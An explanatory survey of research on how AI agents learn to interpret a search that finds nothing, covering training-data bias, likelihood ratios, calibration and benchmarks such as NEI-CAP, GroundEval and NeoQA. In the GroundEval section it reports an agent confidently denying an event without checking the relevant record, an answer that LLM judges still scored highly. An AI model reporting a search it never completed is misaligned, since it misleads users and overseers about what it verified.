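A poor choice of training examples can do as much damage as a poor reward. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) studies how models learn the label "not enough information" (NEI). Its testing method, NEI-CAP, records how each example of insufficient evidence was constructed and checks whether a model trained on examples constructed one way recognises those constructed in other ways.

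The main experiments used SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. The researchers kept the supported and refuted claims comparable and changed only the evidence attached to the NEI examples:

| Kind of NEI example | Evidence the model sees |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | An empty field or a fixed "no evidence" marker |
| Random | A passage on an unrelated subject |
| Position-biased | Sentences from a predictable place in a document |
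| Near miss | A passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it |
| Cited | A sentence from a cited document that doesn't settle the claim |

Three small language models trained on placeholders got perfect scores when the test also used placeholders, but scored zero on near misses and cited sentences. The result was the same in all fifteen training runs, five for each model. The models had learned to recognise an empty page, and never answered "not enough information" (NEI) when the page contained relevant text.

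Some near misses might have contained enough evidence to settle their claims, so two people reviewed 250 of them along with the cited sentences. They judged the evidence insufficient in 89%, which means about one in nine of the automatically built examples had a wrong or doubtful label. After further filtering, the researchers set aside 54 hard cases for testing. The next table shows how many of these cases DeBERTa, one of the three models, recognised after different kinds of training.

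| Training examples | Share of 54 hard cases recognised |
|---|---|
| Placeholders | 0% |
| Position-biased | 0% |
| Random passages | 22% |
| Mixture of the three easy kinds | 18% |
| Cited sentences | 68% |
| Near misses | 69% |
| Mixture of the two hard kinds | 77% |
| Mixture of all five kinds | 92% |

The model trained on placeholders gave "not enough info" an average probability of only 1.3% on the hard cases, so these weren't close decisions. Most of its errors were "supported" verdicts. An agent that made the same error would mistake an article about another bridge for corroboration.

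Training can also destroy a skill that a model already has. Without extra training, the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 96% of the hard cases, though partly because it answered NEI too often. After training on placeholders, it recognised 1%. After training on all five kinds, it recognised 86% and judged refuted claims much better.

In another comparison, the researchers paired 114 claims first with evidence that settled them and then with evidence that didn't. The model's confidence in the original verdict fell with the weaker evidence, as it should. But the two passages could also differ in length or style, so the drop doesn't prove that the model was judging whether the evidence was sufficient.

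Models trained on placeholders failed in the same way on two collections of Wikipedia claims, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to science. The evidence for larger models is narrower, because the researchers trained only one, Qwen. The 54 cases are too few to compare different kinds of hard example, but a fall from 96% to 1% is far too large to be chance.

An agent that searches the web should be trained on the kinds of silence that searches produce. For a reported bridge collapse, these include empty lists, error messages, old articles about the same bridge and reports of collapses elsewhere. If every training example of silence is an empty list, the agent may not recognise silence in any other form.

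### What if every true example was in the news?

Training examples can also teach an agent the wrong detection probability. The easiest way to collect true events is to take them from news articles, but the press has then reported every true event in the collection, so a good search will find nearly all of them. The agent will learn that finding nothing means the report is false.

None of these studies tests this effect on silence, so what follows is an inference from the coverage figures and how training works. Suppose a developer wants the agent to judge reports of small protests. Newspapers cover 30% of real protests, and the agent's search finds 95% of published stories and never returns a false confirmation. The developer collects 1,000 true reports and 1,000 false ones.

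| | True events from news articles | True events from police records |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the search finds a story | 950 | 285 |
| True, but the search finds nothing | 50 | 715 |
| False, and the search finds nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of unconfirmed reports that are true | 5% | 42% |

An agent trained on the first collection would learn to give an unconfirmed protest a 5% chance of being real, when the right figure is 42%. A proper scoring rule wouldn't fix this, because it rewards probabilities that match the training examples, even if those examples don't represent the world. On the first collection, answering 42% for unconfirmed protests would give an average Brier score of 0.18, about four times as bad as the 0.045 for answering 5%. Training would therefore push an agent that started at 42% towards 5%.

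Existing question sets for training forecasters may have a milder form of this problem. Turtel and colleagues used later news articles to decide whether each event had happened, and left out events whose outcome remained unclear. A question about a real event that the press ignored may therefore have been dropped or answered "no". AlphaBet took its questions from a betting site, where people mostly bet on events that attract attention. Both sets suit forecasts of elections and tariffs, but they are poor guides to how much weight to give silence about a village flood.

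### Drawing true events from other records

The remedy is to take true events from records that don't depend on the news. Oliver and Myers used police permits and logs this way to measure press coverage in Madison. Seismic catalogues, disaster databases and road closure registers could also supply events. A permit only shows that someone planned an event, so the developer would need a log entry or another record to confirm that it took place.

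If the false reports all came from lists of famous hoaxes, the agent could learn to recognise the style of a hoax and ignore the search results. EchoSpec avoids a similar shortcut by using the same generated text for true and false claims and changing only the answer. A developer could likewise change the date in a report of a real earthquake to one on which the catalogue lists none in that area. For strong earthquakes under cities, the catalogue is complete enough that such a report would certainly be false.

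The developer would then search for each report with the tool that the agent will use in practice, limited to pages available at the time. The search has to be real because the developer can't know in advance which events the tool will miss. The same report should also appear with different tools and delays. The agent could then learn that an empty list from live local news should usually lower its estimate that the event happened more than an identical list from foreign papers alone.

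The share of true reports in the training data also matters. If half the training reports are true but only a tenth of users' reports are, the agent's starting estimates will be too high. The developer can match the training share to real use, or state in each example the prior probability that the report is true, so that the agent learns to adjust whatever prior it receives.

Official records also have gaps. Police logs miss some events, and a remote town with no newspaper may not have a searchable log either. An agent trained on Madison and well-monitored earthquake zones would therefore have the least experience with places where silence is the weakest evidence. The developer could use field surveys or military logs for some of these places, but for others the agent would have to rely on a rough estimate.

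### Training or instructions?

Instructions cost far less than training, and a developer can change them in a minute. But telling a model how to reason about silence has had mixed results. Min and colleagues found that different instructions in CROWN-QA often reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. In the flight-booking experiment, asking models to reason step by step didn't meaningfully improve how they updated their beliefs, while Bayesian training nearly doubled their accuracy.

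Training is harder to undo when it goes wrong, as Qwen's collapse after training on placeholders shows. It also can't supply facts that change from one customer to the next. A model may have learned exactly how to use a detection probability and still not know that its owner has blocked every local newspaper. The instructions are the natural place for that information, for example:

> This search tool covers national newspapers but no local ones. New articles usually appear about an hour after publication. An error code means no search took place.

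An agent could use such a note to set its detection probability, and training could teach it what to do with the result.

AI companies give their chatbots standing instructions, called system prompts, but what they publish reveals little about how a model should treat a search that finds nothing. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains the core instructions for current Claude models, in the version used in some chats with web search turned off. These instructions don't apply to the API, which developers use to build their own agents, so those developers have to write their own guidance on how to interpret silence.

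Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the tool descriptions that Claude receives. In a conversation he quotes elsewhere on his blog, Claude described separate blocks of instructions, including guidelines for web search and citations, that are added when a feature is switched on. Claude's account of its own instructions may not be accurate, but it fits what Anthropic states on its page about the published version.

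The lines quoted earlier from the published instructions for Claude and Grok are about what the models remember, and don't cover how much a model should conclude when it searches and finds nothing.

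## How could this judgement be tested?

A test of how well a model weighs missing corroboration should repeat the same report while varying how likely the search was to find confirmation if the event had happened. The probability the model assigns to the event should change by the right amount each time.

### What to change and what to keep the same

Suppose a model reads that a bridge fell at noon, searches and finds nothing. The tester can change four things that affect the detection probability:

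| What changes | Silence is strong evidence | Silence is weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the event | Two hours | Four minutes |
| Search tool | Works and covers local news | Broken, or covers only foreign newspapers |
| Place | Large city with several newspapers | Remote town with no reporter |
| Type of event | Bridge collapse | Small protest |

A tester can change the time and the tool without rewording the report. With a 30% prior, the correct probability after finding no corroboration is 2% at 14:00 and 29% at 12:04. Changing the place or the event also changes how plausible the report was before the search. A model might give the protest a higher final probability just because protests are common. The tester should therefore state the prior or ask for the model's probability both before and after the search.

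The search results should look the same in both versions, so that the model has to think about the search itself. Min and colleagues' paired questions for CROWN-QA also keep the facts the same, but allow only "no" or "unknown" as answers. SafeActBench compared cases with and without a decisive record, but scored actions instead of probabilities.

A test should compare each model's answers with and without the key evidence, because a tester who looked only at questions with missing evidence could mistake a general habit of abstaining for good judgement. The models that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the key evidence was missing than when it was available.

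A broken tool may fail to complete a search or may return out-of-date information. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying how companies' agents should behave, distinguishes both from an "empty match", where the search worked and found nothing. If the search failed, or if the tool last updated its index before noon, the correct probability stays at 30%. The test should let the model discover either problem, for example by showing an error code or when the index was last updated. Some searches should also return old articles about the same bridge, because in the NEI-CAP experiments some models could recognise an empty page but no other kind of missing evidence.

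### The implied likelihood ratio

The tester can calculate how much weight a model gave to silence from two of its answers:

implied likelihood ratio = odds after the empty search / odds before it

A search that finds nothing should multiply the odds that the event happened by the likelihood ratio of silence, (1 − d) / (1 − f). Suppose that, with either tool, a model gives the bridge collapse a 30% probability before searching and 10% after finding nothing. Its odds fall from 0.43 to 0.11, so its implied likelihood ratio is 0.26 for both tools.

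| Search | Correct probability after silence | Model's answer | Correct ratio | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live local news | 2% | 10% | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| Foreign newspapers only | 26% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.26 |

The model gave too little weight to the first silence and far too much to the second. A tester who averaged the two cases could miss both errors, because the averages are close. Ratios multiply, so the right average is the square root of their product, which is 0.20 for the correct values and 0.26 for the model's.

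The implied ratio doesn't penalise a model for starting from an unusual prior. A model that began at 50% and ended at 5% would have a ratio of about 0.053, almost exactly right for the local news search. But the ratio is undefined if the model starts at 0% or 100%, and zero if it drops to 0%, so the tester needs a rule for such answers.

To know the correct ratio, the tester also has to measure d by running the search tool on real events of the same kind. The ratio is hardest to estimate when d is high. If the tool finds 95 out of 100 real events, d could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, and the correct ratio from about 0.02 to 0.11. If it finds 20 out of 100, the correct ratio is between about 0.73 and 0.88, which is precise enough for most purposes.

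A wrong ratio can come from a bad estimate of d or from misusing a good one. *BASIL* (2025), a method for studying whether models change their beliefs to please users, suggests a way to tell which. It asks a model for its prior, the likelihood of the evidence and its posterior, then compares that posterior with the one Bayes' theorem gives. A tester could likewise ask the model for d and f. If it puts d at 75% for the foreign newspapers and f at 2%, its ratio should be 0.26. The model in the table would then have used Bayes' theorem correctly but greatly overestimated foreign coverage, and a note about the tool might be enough to correct the estimate.

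Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made a similar comparison for small language models without chat training. They measured how much evidence changed a model's odds between two options, and compared that with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. In one example, the evidence was a speaker's stated taste for "social observers", and the options were Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. Larger models updated in the right direction more consistently, but all the models updated too little. For the ten models listed in detail, the typical change in log odds was 30% to 48% of what it should have been. A model can therefore rank evidence by strength well and still give all of it too little weight.

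### Do the probabilities match what happened?

A tester who knows which reports were true can measure calibration without knowing the detection probability, which the implied ratio requires. The tester groups the model's answers by the probability it gave and counts how many reports in each group were true. Of 200 reports that the model called 20% likely after no corroboration appeared, about 40 should be true. A reliability curve plots the stated probability against the share of reports that were true in each group, and a perfectly calibrated model's curve is a straight diagonal line.

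The Brier score, one of the proper scoring rules used in training, sums up performance in one number. But neither measure is enough if the tester pools all the searches. Suppose a test has 500 unconfirmed reports after local searches, of which 2% are true, and 500 after foreign searches, of which 26% are true. Overall, 14% are true. A model that always answers 14% is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, even though its answer doesn't depend on the search. Its Brier score is 0.120, compared with 0.106 for a model that correctly answers 2% and 26%. Separate curves for the two kinds of search would reveal the problem.

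Even a model that forecasts well can react too strongly or too weakly to evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to sixteen experimental results, one at a time, and asked after each how likely a biological hypothesis was. It then compared the changes in the models' odds with how often the hypotheses held. In this comparison, a slope of one means the changes were the right size, and a lower slope means they were too large.

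All the models had slopes below one. The lowest was 0.13, for an untrained version of Qwen3 that answered without reasoning, so its changes were about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale. The model with the best Brier score, 0.177, had a slope of 0.41. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could usually rank a true hypothesis above a false one, but their Brier scores were no better than they would have got by always answering 50%.

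These models overreacted, while those in the study by Imran and colleagues underreacted. The studies used different models and standards, since one compared changes with outcomes and the other compared them with the models' own likelihoods. Neither used an empty search as evidence, so they don't show whether models usually give too much or too little weight to missing corroboration.

### Why accuracy misleads when most reports are false

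Suppose a test has 1,000 reports: 900 hoaxes, 40 true events that the press covered and 60 that it didn't. One model answers "false" every time without searching. Another searches, then answers "true" if it finds confirmation and "false" otherwise. It finds 95% of the published stories and mistakes something for confirmation in 2% of the hoaxes.

| Reports | Number | Always "false" | Model that searches |
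|---|---|---|---|
| Hoaxes | 900 | 100% correct | 98% correct |
| True and reported | 40 | 0% correct | 95% correct |
| True but unreported | 60 | 0% correct | 0% correct |
| All | 1,000 | 90% correct | 92% correct |

Searching well takes a model from denying every reported event to confirming nearly all of them, yet it raises overall accuracy by only two points. A test should therefore give separate figures for each kind of report. It should also accept "unconfirmed" as an answer. Otherwise the searching model has to deny all 60 unreported events, and the test can't show whether it would have been more careful.

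However, even a careful model should give the unreported events a low probability, because a real protest that no newspaper covered can look exactly like an invented one. In this example, searches find nothing for 944 reports, 62 of which are true, so without other evidence the model should give about 7% to the unreported events and the hoaxes alike. Separate figures for the two groups show how often a model flatly denies real events, but the tester has to measure calibration after an empty search on both groups together.

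### Did the agent look in the right places?

An agent can also answer "no" correctly by luck, so *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores the agent's search as well as its answer. The questions concern a simulated company with 22,530 recorded events, and some ask whether an expected event, such as a written review of an incident, happened. For these, 70% of the score depends on how the agent reached its answer, including whether it checked the places where a record would be.

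In one case, the agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, denied that an employee had created a page without opening that page. Two other language models judged the answer from its text alone and scored it 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. A test that relies on such judges would give high scores to a confident account of a search that the agent never completed.

Across 39 questions of this type, the agent's answers scored 0.36 with search tools and 0.49 without them. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance, but the tools clearly didn't help much. The company's records are complete by design, so a thorough search always settles the question, and GroundEval therefore doesn't test whether an agent knows that even a thorough search can be weak evidence.

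### Archived searches

A fair test has to give every model the same search results. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, uses saved copies of web pages because live pages change or disappear, which makes comparisons over time unfair. To test how models interpret missing corroboration, a developer could save the search results available at 12:04, 12:30 and 14:00 for a reported collapse, then show every model the results from one of those times.

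Saving pages at the time is important, because a search engine's date filter can't reliably exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before a set date on about 390 forecasting questions. At least one page contained important later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one directly revealed the answer for 41% and 55%, respectively. On a subset of the Google questions, a model's Brier score improved from 0.24 with pages free of later information to 0.11 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer.

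Some leaks came from what a page left out. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. In a test of how an agent interprets missing reports, a leak like this would make their absence much stronger evidence than it was at the time. A later article confirming the event would instead give the agent the report that was missing.

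Even if every page is old, the search engine may rank them with a newer algorithm. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google doesn't bring back its 2022 algorithm for a search limited to 2022. Today's algorithm might put an obscure early report at the top because the event later became famous, which would make d look too high. Saving too few pages makes d look too low, since the model may find nothing only because nobody saved the right page.

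*Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) varied a search tool's cut-off date while keeping the task the same. Agents filled in missing words in summaries of papers on scientific breakthroughs, using Google results only up to a chosen date. The researchers scored how close the completed text was in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. For papers from 2015 with half the words missing, GPT-3.5's score ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 across three cut-off dates. GPT-4o's stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, so the stronger model depended much less on the search.

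One paper concerned the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans identified from remains in a Siberian cave. The agent's search was limited to before 2008. It found nothing useful, reasoned that the work wasn't yet known and completed the text from memory. Its conclusion was sensible, but it already knew about the discovery. The cave did appear online before 2008, mostly in Russian, so an English search could also miss it because of the language.

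The study shows that a tester can change d by moving a date. But it didn't collect probabilities, include false reports or prevent models from using memory. It also relied on Google's date limits, which may have let later information through.

### Live news

Models can't have memorised events that happened after their training. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) use a language model to write questions from recent news and plan to replace them every three months. The main test has 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025. Without search, nine models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of them correctly. With up to five searches and five page visits, thirteen models scored between 11% and 84.5%, and OpenAI's own search system for GPT-5.2 scored 90%.

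Scores depended on the search system as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' tools but 40% with Anthropic's own search system. GPT-4.1 improved from 62.5% with one search to 72.5% with five. A detection probability measured for one combination of model and search tool therefore shouldn't be reused for another.

LiveNewsBench doesn't test how an agent interprets a lack of coverage, because every question has an answer in the news. Its events come from Wikipedia's list of major current events, and its articles come mostly from about 100 well-known outlets. An agent could score 100% without ever deciding whether an unreported event happened.

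*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses more obscure events. Its 335 human-written questions each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days, from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and lists of software flaws. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, an older test whose answers models may remember. Human searchers solved about 30% of the questions on both tests, so the new questions weren't simply harder.

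Researchers found that agents often search to confirm what they already remember. On questions from BrowseComp-Plus, more than half the agents' queries used ideas from their own reasoning instead of from pages they had found. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

They also ran an experiment that comes close to an empty search, removing every document that supported the right answer but leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. From memory alone, six models had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. When the models searched the reduced collection, that fell to 6.2%.

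The detection probability in this experiment was zero, so an agent that knew about the removal should have kept its remembered answer, but the agents weren't told. With a good search tool, finding no support would be a reason to doubt a memory, so giving up the right answer isn't necessarily bad reasoning. The misleading documents may also have led the agents to wrong answers. A better test of how agents respond to missing corroboration would tell them in half the runs that the collection was incomplete. It would also ask for their confidence before and after searching.

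LiveBrowseComp's questions all have answers that a searcher can find, so they don't test whether an agent can tell that a reported event did not happen. But its sources, such as earthquake records, could supply real events for such a test and for training.

### Invented events

A tester who invents the events can control exactly what the evidence contains. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 15 fictional timelines of ten events each and 1,800 news articles about them. They then asked models the same question with all the necessary articles and with some of them removed. Models chose from seven answers, one of which was that the question couldn't be answered.

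Of 5,959 test items, 4,802 had no justified answer, so a model that always chose "unanswerable" would have been 81% accurate. The researchers therefore scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable items, which is zero if either accuracy is zero. The best model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored 53.2 out of 100. On questions that combined two facts, it was right 79% of the time when the evidence was complete, but recognised missing evidence only 42% of the time.

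NeoQA gives the articles directly to the model, so it doesn't test searching. It also has no questions where the model can conclude from missing coverage that an event didn't happen. A developer could add some by inventing newspapers with known coverage rates. If one paper covered 95% of the bridge closures in its town and another covered 20%, the developer would know d exactly, and the model could estimate it from each paper's back issues.

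Even when events are invented, a model can answer some questions about them without the evidence. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of NeoQA's two-fact questions without seeing any articles, whereas random guessing would have given 25%. Glockner and colleagues suspect that it could guess the answers because a similar model had written them.

Models may also suspect that the events are invented. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) showed four models single news passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 92% to 100% of the fabricated passages, but also 20% to 68% of the genuine ones, because they couldn't check events after their knowledge cutoffs. A test built on live news has the same problem to a lesser degree.

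The implied likelihood ratio partly corrects for this, because it measures the change from the model's starting probability. But a model that thinks someone staged the whole search may ignore missing corroboration. The tester could check for this by running the same design on a smaller set of real events. If the implied ratios differ widely between real and invented events with the same detection probability, the invented ones aren't a reliable guide to how the model would treat real reports.
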